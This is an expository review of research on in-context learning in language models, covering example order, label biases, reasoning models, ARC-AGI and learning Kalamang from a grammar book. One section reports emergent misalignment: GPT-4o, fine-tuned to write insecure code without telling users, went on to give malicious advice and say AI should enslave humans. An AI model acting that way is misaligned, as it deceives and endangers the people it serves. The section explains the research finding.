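Gibson and colleagues also showed that a task vector can hold a newly estimated rule as well as a pointer to an old one. They built a simpler network with no induction head, which had to pass all its information about the chain through a task vector. When trained on many chains and given a vector of about 100 numbers, enough for every entry in a ten-by-ten table, it predicted new chains nearly as well as possible. Finding a task vector inside a language model therefore doesn't show whether the model has recognized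 a rule from training or estimated a new one.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), which first described these phases, argues that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms and that general claims about it may not be possible. This fits Gibson and colleagues' results, in which the same architecture learned different methods depending on its data and how long it was trained.

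Shen and colleagues' objection applies to these experiments too, because the new tasks came from the same family as the training tasks. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a network trained on linear functions and cosines failed on compositions of the two. The paper contrasts such networks with language models, which handle a much wider range of tasks.

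### Models trained on DNA and video

If the ability to learn from examples in a prompt came from something specific to human language, a model trained on other data shouldn't have it. Breslow and colleagues tested this with Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA sequences. They compared it with Qwen3 language models that had not been instruction-tuned.

Evo2 and Qwen3 had to work out 100 rules for changing strings of eight bits, such as reversing the string or turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. The researchers gave the models between 1 and 128 examples, writing the bits as two randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2 and two randomly chosen digits for Qwen3.

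Accuracy generally rose by a similar amount each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% of the strings exactly right, and the largest Qwen3 model got nearly 35%. A baseline that always guessed the most common output did not improve with more examples. With one example, Evo2 did much worse than this baseline, so the results are evidence of many-shot rather than one-shot learning.

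There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so 128 examples cover half of them, and for some rules a model could do well by copying the output of a similar string. Copying can't explain success when the rule is to flip all the bits, because no two strings have the same output, so the right answer never appears as the output of an example. The largest Evo2 model still got this rule right in five of eight trials, while the largest Qwen3 model got none right.

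Evo2 shows that a model can learn to use examples without training on human language. But the study doesn't show that DNA models are better at this. Qwen3 did far better when the prompts used ordinary 0s and 1s, and Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that long strings of a few repeated symbols look much more like Evo2's training data than Qwen3's.

The evidence from video is newer and harder to interpret. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, tested two commercial video generators, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, without changing their weights. One task was to recolour an image by a rule they had made up. If r, g and b are the amounts of red, green and blue in a pixel, from 0 to 255, the new values are

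r′ = 255 − b, g′ = g, b′ = (r + 128) mod 256.

A pixel with values (200, 50, 30) becomes (225, 50, 72). The prompt always stated the rule in words, but without examples Omni did no better than leaving the image unchanged. For still images, the researchers tried 32 ways of arranging the prompt. One example reduced the error in 31 of them, and four examples reduced it further in 28.

Showing only a recoloured image, without the original, helped almost as much as showing a complete pair. This suggests that much of the first example's benefit came from showing what the output should look like. The further gains may involve learning the rule, but Hochlehnert and colleagues say that improvement with more examples isn't enough to distinguish recognition from learning. On some other tasks, extra examples made the results worse, often because the model mixed elements of several examples into its output.

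These prompts also contained written instructions, so the results don't show that the ability is independent of language. In an earlier experiment, *Video In-context Learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used prompts without text, giving a model example clips followed by the start of a new clip. The model's continuation kept the new clip's content but followed what happened in the examples.

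## Rules, shortcuts and accidental patterns taken from the examples

A handful of examples nearly always fits more than one rule. Suppose a model has to label the last pair of numbers here:

```
12, 85 = Baz
64, 20 = Rud
31, 77 = Baz
90, 42 = Rud
80, 70 =
```

| Rule that fits all four examples | Label for 80, 70 |
|---|---|
| "Baz" if the second number is larger | Rud |
| "Baz" if the first number is below 50 | Rud |
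| "Baz" if the second number is above 50 | Baz |
| The two labels take turns | Baz |

The examples don't determine which label is right, so the answer depends on which patterns the model tends to follow. The last rule comes only from the order in which somebody happened to type the examples, but language models do pick up patterns like this.

### Order and recency

Researchers noticed these accidental patterns soon after GPT-3 appeared. In 2021 Tony Zhao and colleagues reported that the model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt and labels near its end. Yao Lu and colleagues studied the order of examples in 2022. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Order Matters* that reordering the same examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and that the worst orders reduced accuracy on some tasks to nearly the level of guessing.

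Li and colleagues then measured the effect in 15 newer models, on tasks such as sorting news stories and solving maths problems. They drew ten sets of examples for each task and put each set in ten different orders. On average, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when they reordered a set and 2.3 points when they replaced the examples, so order mattered almost as much as the choice of examples.

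With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten orders will typically be about 6 points apart. That is much less than the swings in GPT-3, though the tests were different. Larger models were generally a little steadier than smaller ones. But GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model in the study, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the order of its examples mattered more than the choice of examples. The study did not include the leading models of the time.

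No order of the examples seems to be good in general. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on a separate set of labelled questions and kept the best one, which did nearly as well on the real test as the order that turned out to be best there. But the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another. The method also needs about 250 extra labelled questions, and anyone who has those could put some of them in the prompt.

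A model can have a bias towards recent examples even when their order has little effect on its answers. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how three open models with 3 to 4 billion weights label sentences with invented words. In these models, attention heads in the middle layers mark each label with the class of the sentence before it. When the model reaches the new sentence, later heads find labels with a matching mark and copy them. About two dozen other heads counteract the models' recency bias by suppressing whichever label came last. When Gao and Gao disabled these heads, the models leaned towards the most recent label, but they also became much more confident in the right one on average.

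### The pull towards "which number is larger"

The "Baz" and "Rud" puzzle is based on an experiment by Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so the possible inputs form a grid of 10,000 points. A straight line divides the grid into "Baz" and "Rud", and different versions of the task differ only in the line's angle, θ. If the line runs through the middle of the grid, a pair (n₁, n₂) is above it when

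(n₂ − 49.5) cos θ > (n₁ − 49.5) sin θ.

At 0° only the second number matters, and at 90° only the first. At 45° the rule is n₂ > n₁. At other angles, the model has to weigh the two numbers against each other.

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. Confavreux and colleagues gave it up to 200 examples of each label, then mapped what it had learned by asking it about every pair on the grid.

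When the prompt had few examples, the maps showed that the model tended to spread a label along rows and columns. If the prompt labelled a pair starting with 64 as "Rud", the model tended to give other pairs starting with 64 the same label. It also tended to place the boundary near the diagonal, as if the label depended on which number was larger.

The first habit should help when only one number matters, and the second when the line is at 45°. The model did do better at 0°, 45° and 90° than at angles in between, although the versions should be about equally hard. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the model's answers. The line was too steep when the true angle was 30° and too shallow when it was 60°, so both errors were towards the diagonal. The biases were still detectable after 200 examples of each label.

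Accuracy alone can hide a bias like this. Suppose the true line is at 30°, but a model answers "Baz" whenever the second number is larger. The two rules disagree only in the wedges between the line and the diagonal, so the model would still be right on about 89% of the grid. They disagree on (80, 70), for example, because it is above the 30° line but its second number is smaller.

Confavreux and colleagues think the habits come from pretraining. Comparing two numbers is common in ordinary text, while drawing a line at 30° is not. The same two habits appeared in Qwen3-8B and in versions of Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion weights, even though several newer and larger models learned the task less well than Llama-3-8B. They also appeared, more weakly, when the researchers replaced the numbers with adjectives ranging from "Abysmal" to "Amazing". Experiments with a small GPT-2 model in *Can In-Context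 Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also support the pretraining explanation. The model handled unfamiliar mathematical functions by selecting from the functions that its pretraining covered.

### Labels that take turns

Confavreux and colleagues also arranged the examples so that the labels strictly alternated (Baz, Rud, Baz, Rud). The two labels were still equally common, and every label was still correct. In all ten runs, the model answered "Baz" for the next pair whatever numbers it contained, even if the prompt had already labelled that pair "Rud".

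The model had taken the order of the labels as the rule. This is a reasonable inference for a system that predicts text, because hundreds of labels would almost never alternate by chance, and the alternation predicts each new label perfectly without the numbers. Longer cycles had a smaller effect. When the pattern repeated only every eight labels, accuracy was about the same as with a random order.

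A user who wants a balanced prompt can easily create a pattern by accident, for example by alternating positive and negative reviews. Balancing the labels keeps the model from favouring one for being more frequent, but the model may follow the alternation instead. Shuffling the examples removes the pattern.

### The same examples used for fine-tuning

For comparison, Confavreux and colleagues fine-tuned fresh copies of Llama-3-8B on the examples they had put in the prompts. The two methods needed similar numbers of examples and reached similar accuracy on new pairs. Fine-tuning made the model more confident in its answers. The fine-tuned copies also did better at 0°, 45° and 90°, but their answers shifted less toward the diagonal.

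The researchers measured how similar the network's activations were for different inputs, and found that fine-tuning and prompting gave very different results. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activations had collapsed into two clusters pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. With prompting, the activations for different inputs stayed much more distinct through all the layers. They also differed between pairs that had been in the prompt and pairs that hadn't, and were similar among pairs from the prompt even when the labels differed.

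A fine-tuned network therefore seems to discard whatever the task doesn't need, while a prompted one keeps it. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this could explain why fine-tuning on a few examples sometimes generalises worse than prompting. But they showed only that the two differences occur together, and didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers would change. The collapse was also weaker with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts changes to the weights.

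They argue that their results fit a model that infers the task using priors from pretraining better than one that literally runs gradient descent. The contrast in activations counts against the idea that prompting is a form of fine-tuning, but it bears less on von Oswald and colleagues' proposal, as do the results of Shen and colleagues.

### Nine formal tasks and up to 100 examples

Number pairs are only one family of tasks. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) tested nine tasks from computer science, mostly written in arbitrary symbols so that the models had to rely on the examples. De Wynter also argues that in-context learning meets a formal definition of learning, but the experiments measure how well it works.

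The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all from 2023 or 2024. Each made about 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. De Wynter deliberately gave 5% of the items the wrong label, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score about 95%. The table shows the models' average score with the best type of prompt, and the best score by any one model.

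| Task | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 96% |
| Does a path visit every point of a network once? | 89% | 93% |
| Is a vending machine's final balance correct? | 81% | 94% |
| Does a string of 0s and 1s have an even number of 0s? | 80% | 90% |
| Do these moves join two parts of a path through a maze? | 77% | 83% |
| Do these operations turn one string into another? | 73% | 92% |
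| Do these moves lead from the start of a maze to the exit? | 63% | 70% |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61% | 77% |
| What is a vending machine's final balance? | 16% | 20% |

In seven of the nine tasks, the best average came with 50 or 100 examples, many more than people usually put in a prompt. Part of the improvement came from the models learning the answer format rather than the rule. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as wrong, and with two examples and no instruction, the models averaged 9% on joining paths through a maze. Guessing yes or no would have scored about 50%, so most of those answers must have been in the wrong format.

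De Wynter also replaced the instruction with random words. Accuracy started very low, occasionally at zero, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy with a real instruction. By then the examples must have conveyed nearly everything the instruction would have. In another version, the examples included written reasoning, and de Wynter replaced both that and the instruction with random words. Average accuracy fell to 23%, mostly because answers were badly formed, but GPT-4 Turbo still got 76% on turning one string into another.

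To test what the models had learned, de Wynter changed the test items while keeping each rule the same, for instance by using mazes of a different size from those in the examples. Accuracy fell across five test sets, each less like the examples than the last. The decline was steepest when the models reasoned in writing, with a slope of −1.4, compared with −0.4 when the prompt contained only examples. De Wynter concludes that the models rely on statistical features of the prompt and overfocus on misleading ones, so in-context learning is "not a robust mechanism for learning".

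The direction of the change supports this, but the average changes are small for such a strong conclusion. If the slopes are in percentage points per test set, the total loss was about 6 points with written reasoning and 2 without it. The slopes also varied widely between tasks, from almost zero for computing a balance, which the models could barely do anyway, to −1.7 for reversing strings.

De Wynter's second argument is that accuracy differed by as much as 31 points between closely related tasks. A simple machine with a fixed amount of memory can both find "abcabb" in a string and check a route through a maze, yet the models nearly mastered the first and struggled with the second. The tasks are alike in this sense, but a maze laid out as text is surely harder to read than a row of letters. Older methods, such as decision trees and nearest neighbours, beat the average language model on several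 tasks, but this comparison is also uneven because each method had 2,000 training examples.

Accidental features mattered less here than in other studies. Shuffling the examples made little difference. GPT-4o did at least as well when every example had a negative label, although its results varied more. In contrast, the smaller models in Liu's experiment nearly always answered "cat" when every example was labelled "cat". GPT-4o is much more capable than those models, and most of de Wynter's prompts explained the task, which gave it another source of information about when to answer yes.

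De Wynter excluded models that reason at length before answering, but expects that they would do better on these tasks and still struggle when the test items differ from the examples.

### When examples hurt reasoning models

Examples in a prompt can make reasoning models perform worse. The best-known warning is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on one of the first open reasoning models. The report states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance, and it advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format.

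*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI has given similar advice about its own reasoning models, recommending that users avoid chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for step-by-step working or demonstrate it. The advice does not cover all examples, and the company's developer guide still uses them. Unlike a labelled review, which only shows what the user wants, a worked solution also shows the model how to think, which a reasoning model has already been trained to do.

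Wang and colleagues tested whether poor examples were to blame. For each test question, they chose high-quality DeepSeek-R1 solutions to the most similar questions and gave them as examples to five open models with up to 32 billion weights. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% and three lowered it by as much as 35%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the losses were 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. Some of the models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the style of the examples was almost certainly familiar to them.

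Part of the explanation is copying. One example asked for the smallest difference between two four-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8, and its solution split the digits into two groups adding up to about 18. The test question also involved the digits 1 to 8, but asked about divisibility by 22. The model reused the two groups of 18. (This is not as bad a mistake as Wang and colleagues suggest. If a number uses each of these digits once and is divisible by 11, the digits in alternate places really must add up to 18 each.)

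In another case, the model failed to adapt a method. The example had a rule against choosing neighbours, and its solution listed every forbidden pair. The test question, about a row of 16 chairs, only ruled out choosing three consecutive chairs, so the model should have listed every forbidden set of three. Instead, it copied the example's rule and banned all neighbours, which would exclude allowed choices such as chairs 1, 2 and 4.

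To find out where the damage occurs, Wang and colleagues split the process into two parts. If x is the question, z the working, y the answer and D the examples, then

P(y, z | x, D) = P(z | x, D) P(y | x, z, D).

The examples can affect the model's working, the step from the working to the answer, or both. The researchers let the model write its working with one example in the prompt, then deleted the example before the model gave its answer. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt but lower than with no examples, so the remaining loss must have come from the working.

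They then had the model compare the example with the new question, note which ideas carried over, and solve the question from those notes without the example's solution in view. This did better than using no examples. A seven-billion-weight model gained 12 points on AIME, and GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, went from 34% to 48%. The examples therefore contained useful information that the models had missed when they read them and went straight to the question.

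Copying can set in quickly. In several small models that process both images and text, the first example accounted for 86 to 100% of the total loss in accuracy, according to *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026). Other small models lost almost no accuracy at first but got gradually worse as the prompt grew, because more of their answers were malformed.

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite of Wang and colleagues. They gave models up to 128 worked solutions to maths problems and detective stories. As the number of examples rose, ordinary models performed erratically and often got worse, while reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 itself, generally improved. One of them, Qwen3-14B, got 66% of geometry problems right with 16 examples and 73% with 128, and its working became about a quarter shorter.

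Differences between the two studies may explain their conflicting results. Wang and colleagues deliberately picked the most similar problems. When Chung and colleagues did the same, their models did worse than with dissimilar problems or an ordinary selection. Similar examples helped only on a simpler task, sorting customers' banking questions, where similar questions tend to have the same label. In mathematics, two problems can share most of their wording but need different methods, so the most similar example can be the most misleading. The number of examples matters too, because a model can easily copy a single solution as a template, which is harder to do with dozens of different ones. But the gain from 16 to 128 examples doesn't show how either number compares with no examples.

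Order also mattered more in reasoning tasks than in classification. When Chung and colleagues put the same examples in five random orders, the spread in accuracy stayed small in classification but grew in reasoning tasks as they added examples. Arranging the examples so that each led smoothly to the next raised accuracy by as much as 5.4 points on one maths task. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models learn from the sequence as a student would from a course. It could also mean that a long prompt full of worked solutions is more likely to contain one that misleads the model.

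Capable models have less to gain from examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples mainly got recent strong models to put their answers in the expected format. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about scenarios with altered rules, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them. On a test of reasoning about generalisations such as "birds fly", reported in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), examples raised the score of Claude 3 Haiku by 25 points and lowered that of the larger Claude 3 Opus by 7.

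Small drops in accuracy also need careful interpretation. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested 12 open models in Ukrainian. Examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points when models sorted news stories, but by only 3.4 points when they predicted the outcomes of court cases. Ovcharov cut each court case to 300 characters to fit it into the prompt, which may have removed most of the useful information. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, got worse on both tasks. Ovcharov argues that the examples actively harmed it, because its accuracy on news recovered when it could no longer attend to them. But the model had lost only five stories out of 204, and it regained seven.

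The large gains on news weren't all due to learning either. Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without examples and 54.4% with them. Guessing among the seven categories would score about 14%, so without examples the model must often have failed to name a category at all.

Examples can still help current models a great deal when the task is unfamiliar and the models can't reason at length. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a puzzle in which fruit names are arranged in a hidden layout and the model must say which fruit is two steps to the right. With little or no reasoning allowed, examples substantially helped GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, and GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 examples. A control experiment showed that the models weren't just ruling out fruits they had already seen as answers.

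### Taking too much from narrow examples

A model can also learn a far broader rule from examples than their writer intended. The clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. Afonin and colleagues (2025) reported a similar effect in prompts, where bad examples from one narrow area led to bad answers in other areas without any change to the weights.

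The effect extends beyond bad behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on harmless facts about an unnamed historical figure can make it adopt that person's outlook on unrelated questions, such as ethics. The blog post *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. However, sets of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names didn't have this effect in a prompt, although they had produced odd generalisations in fine-tuning.

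A model would choose the broader rule because of its prior. An assistant that sabotages only code and one that is malicious in general are about equally likely to give an answer containing insecure code, so the examples do little to distinguish them. The choice then depends on the prior, which favors general malice because text written by people contains many characters who are malicious in general and very few who are treacherous about software but kind about everything else.

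In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found something consistent with this in fine-tuned models. They could train a model to misbehave only on the training subject, but they had to add a special term to the training objective to do so. The general solution, in which the model also misbehaves on other subjects, fitted the training data better, withstood disturbances better and had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text.

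This looks like the reverse of what people did with "fep", whose meaning they narrowed after seeing three Dalmatians. The same reasoning doesn't carry over to a prompt, because the examples there aren't random draws. The user chooses the questions, and someone who asks only about code will get only answers about code, whatever the assistant is like. A long run of bad answers about code therefore doesn't show whether the malice is confined to code.

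On this account, extra information should be able to change the result, and in fine-tuning it does. When Betley and colleagues gave the insecure code an innocent purpose, such as a class on computer security, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The code was just as insecure, but a helpful teacher could have written it for such a class.

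## Tasks and facts the model has not met before

What a model learned in pretraining can lead to wrong answers, and it also makes correct answers hard to interpret. If the training data included a task, the examples in the prompt may have contributed little to a correct answer. Researchers have therefore looked for tasks and facts that can't have been in the training data.

### Ruling out prior exposure

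Abstract labels can be new names for categories the model already knows, so a stricter test also needs unfamiliar content. Kossen and colleagues used private messages for this. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created CL-bench, a set of tasks that come with long documents to learn from. Their experts invented material (such as the laws of a fictional country), altered real material (such as a scientific definition), or chose something very recent or obscure.

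They then checked the result by removing the documents. Without them, GPT-5.1, the best model in their study, solved 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks, so it wasn't answering from memory.

The 0.9% shows that models need the documents to solve the tasks, but not that everything in the documents is new to them. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement, about 17 on average, so a model could know most of the content and still fail. For example, one requirement is to give the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* as it appears in a source in the prompt, and that budget is public knowledge.

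No test can be completely unfamiliar to a model. A puzzle written yesterday can't have its answer in the training data, but its rule may be an old one, such as "reflect the shape". Even a new rule will be made of familiar parts, such as counting or comparing. People also need such parts, as the children who knew no colour words showed.

### Finding a rule and following one

Here are two sentences in a made-up language:

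```
miro talu-ka ven = the dog sees the child
talu miro-ka ven = the child sees the dog
```

Suppose a prompt contains a few example sentences in an unfamiliar language, along with the fact that "sipa" means "cat", and the task is to translate "the cat sees the dog". The likely answer is "sipa miro-ka ven". Reaching it requires inferring from the examples that the verb comes last and that "-ka" marks whoever is seen. The examples don't quite prove the rule about "-ka", because it could also mark the second noun whatever its role.

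If a grammar of the language stated the rule and listed the words, you would get the same answer without having to choose between explanations of "-ka". The hard part would be finding the rule among hundreds of others, combining it with them and applying it without mistakes.

Both are in-context learning in the broad sense, but only finding the rule from examples is few-shot learning. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, so a test that mixes them is hard to interpret.

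### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI, originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is the best-known test of inferring rules from a few examples. François Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, because a system can get good at any fixed task with enough practice. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, followed by a new input grid. The solver has to produce the matching output grid with every cell correct.

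This made-up puzzle is simpler than most. G is a green cell, Y is a yellow one and dots are empty.

```
EXAMPLE 1
. . . . .        . . . . .
. G G G .        . G G G .
. G . G .   ->   . G Y G .
. G G G .        . G G G .
. . . . .        . . . . .
```

EXAMPLE 2
G G G . . .        G G G . . .
G . G . G .   ->   G Y G . G .
G G G . G .        G G G . G .
. . . . G G        . . . . G G

NEW INPUT
. . . . . . . . .
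G G G G . G G G .
G . . G . G . . .
G G G G . G G G .
. . . . . . . . .
```

Most people would colour the two empty cells inside the left-hand shape yellow and leave the right-hand shape alone, because it has a gap. Both examples fit equally well with a rule that an empty cell turns yellow if it has green directly above, below, left and right of it. No cell in the new grid meets that condition, so this rule would change nothing.

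People prefer the first rule because they think of the green cells as a fence with an inside. Chollet designed the puzzles to depend on basic knowledge of this kind, about objects, counting and simple geometry, and not on language or school learning. The test therefore assumes a prior, but Chollet intended it to be one that everyone shares, so that solvers differ in how they use the examples.

Scores rose slowly at first and then very quickly. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts.

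| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| 2020 | Winner of the first public competition | about 20% | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| 2024 | Winner of the ARC Prize competition | 53.5% | |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% |

The o3 preview reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with far more computing power. For comparison, LeGris and colleagues (2024) gave its public puzzles to more than 1,700 people in *H-ARC*. The average score on the harder half was about 64%, with three attempts allowed.

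Some of these systems did not learn from the prompt alone. The 2020 winner was a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The 2024 winner fine-tuned a language model on each test puzzle's own examples before answering, which changed its weights. The jump from GPT-4o to the o3 preview is more relevant here because o3's weights stayed fixed. o3 also reasoned at length before answering, which lets a model write out a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails.

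### Training on similar puzzles

The o3 preview's training data included about three-quarters of the 400 puzzles that Chollet had published for training. Later models have probably seen a good deal of ARC material too. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which organises the competition, noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's standard colour names in its reasoning, such as green for 3, although the Foundation's prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC. A model would be unlikely to guess which colour each digit stands for.

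A high score on the test puzzles is still good evidence that a model can infer a rule from two or three examples. The organisers keep these puzzles hidden, and their rules differ from those in the published set. To solve one, a model has to use the pairing of inputs and outputs, because the same input grid would need a different answer if the examples were different.

Practice on ARC puzzles does weaken the conclusion that a model could learn an unfamiliar kind of rule. After hundreds of these puzzles, even a new one is of a familiar type, and the solver expects shapes to be filled, reflected, moved until they hit something or sorted by size. It has a prior over ARC rules, as Garg's network had over linear functions. Matching networks likewise did worse when the new classes were unlike the old ones.

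Language models that had done well on the first version of ARC-AGI dropped to single-digit scores on ARC-AGI-2. If their skill were general, the drop might have been smaller, but the new puzzles were also deliberately harder, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from unfamiliarity. Scores recovered quickly, and the reason for that is also unclear, because models got better at reasoning in general during the same months in which developers could train on puzzles of the new type.

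ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, no longer includes examples. It consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules by playing, so it does not measure few-shot learning.

### Kalamang from a grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and the web has almost no text in it. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) chose it for this reason in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. They gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. The whole book was too long for most models at the time, so the researchers gave them long extracts or passages selected for each sentence.

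One of the researchers also learned Kalamang from the same materials and took the test. The scores use chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference translation.

| | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Human learner | 51.6 | 57.0 |

The human learner's lead was larger for translation into Kalamang, where a model's fluency in English helps least because the model has to produce the unfamiliar words and endings. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take the whole book in one prompt, translated English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

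This improvement in translation could have come from the book's explanations of the language or from its sample sentences with translations, which a model can use as ordinary few-shot examples. Aycock and colleagues (2025) tested each part alone in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* Almost all of the improvement came from the translated sentences, and the explanations added little or nothing.

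The results were much the same for Nepali and Guarani, which appeared in the models' pretraining data. A small conventional translation model fine-tuned on the Kalamang sentences did about as well as the language model did with the book.

Grammatical information did help models with two other tasks that Aycock and colleagues tested, judging whether sentences were grammatical and labelling the parts of words. One possible reason for the difference is that translating a sentence requires the right words first. A sample sentence supplies words and their order together, while a model has to find a paragraph on verb endings, understand it and apply it to words from somewhere else. The chrF measure may add to the effect, because a translation with the right words and a wrong ending loses only a few points.

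The models tested learned Kalamang mainly from the examples in the grammar book. They were models from 2024 that mostly answered without long written reasoning. A model that can first write out which rules apply might get more from the book's explanations.

### Hundreds and thousands of examples

GPT-3's small context window limited how many examples a prompt could hold. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave hundreds or thousands of examples to Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose window held up to a million tokens. Its performance improved on a wide range of tasks, including translation into languages with little training text, summarising, planning and mathematics.

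Pretraining could do little to help with some of their tasks, and it hindered the model on others. When the sentiment labels for financial news were reversed, the model did badly with a few examples, but with enough examples its accuracy approached its accuracy with the ordinary labels. Kossen and colleagues had seen progress on reversed labels level off, but they measured the models' certainty and used models with much smaller context windows.

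In another task, the inputs were lists of up to 64 numbers, and the model had to learn a linear rule that sorted them into two classes. It did nearly as well as a nearest-neighbour program given the same examples. As in the earlier experiment with lists of 16 numbers, the model may only have compared each new list with the examples.

A third task is harder to solve by copying the answers from a similar example. The model received strings of 20 binary digits and had to state, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Changing the first digit changes every answer, so the answers for two nearly identical strings can differ at every position. Accuracy rose as the number of examples grew into the thousands.

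Models did not always learn more from input-output pairs when given more examples. For some reasoning tasks, Agarwal and colleagues filled the prompt with problems but left out the solutions, and this also worked well. Such a prompt can show the model what kind of problem is coming but not how to solve it, so this again looks like task recognition. On some tasks, performance peaked and then declined as the prompt got longer, and the order of the examples still mattered.

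The "few" in "few-shot" described how many examples fitted into a prompt in 2020, and is not a limit on the method. It also implies efficient learning, which doesn't hold for longer prompts. Learning from three examples is remarkable in a way that learning from 3,000 is not, since 3,000 would make a respectable set for fine-tuning. A score obtained with a thousand examples is good evidence that a model can learn a mapping without changing its weights, but no evidence that it can do so from only a few examples.

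### Invented facts in the prompt and in the weights

A developer with enough material to fine-tune a model could instead put that material in a prompt. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used nonsense words to write facts about things that don't exist, so that no model could have met them. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these facts and put the same facts in another copy's prompt, then asked both copies questions that required a small inference.

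Suppose the material includes the sentence "Vorns are heavier than tesks." One question might be whether tesks are lighter than vorns, which only restates the sentence in reverse. Another might combine two facts: if all vorns are mips and all mips have tails, do vorns have tails?

Overall, the models drew such inferences more flexibly from the prompt than from fine-tuning. The difference was largest on a set of invented descriptions of people. After fine-tuning on statements that named a person and then described them, the model could rarely name the person from the description, but it nearly always could when the same statements were in the prompt. Earlier researchers had called this failure of fine-tuning the "reversal curse".

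A likely reason is that training on "Vorns are heavier than tesks" adjusts the weights to make "tesks" more probable after "Vorns are heavier than". This adjustment need not make "vorns" more probable after a question about tesks. When the sentence is in the prompt, both words are present as the model computes its answer, so attention can locate the sentence from either word.

Fine-tuned models could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge, such as a hierarchy of categories with shared properties. They also did well on questions that only rephrased their training data, and some inferences were difficult with either method. So prompting has an advantage only for particular kinds of inference.

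Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap. They had a model read the facts in a prompt and write down what followed from them, then added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then worked much better, and sometimes better than prompting. The flexibility had come from processing the facts in context, and training on the conclusions could transfer some of it into the weights.

In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the model could use facts in its prompt in ways that it could not after fine-tuning on the same sentences. The facts aren't few-shot examples, but the results are evidence against the idea that a prompt is merely a weaker substitute for training.

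### New rules in long documents

CL-bench is a much harder test of this ability. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 collections of material, and Dou and colleagues report that each collection and its tasks took experts about 20 hours to write. Ten models from late 2025 and earlier, all with reasoning switched on, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

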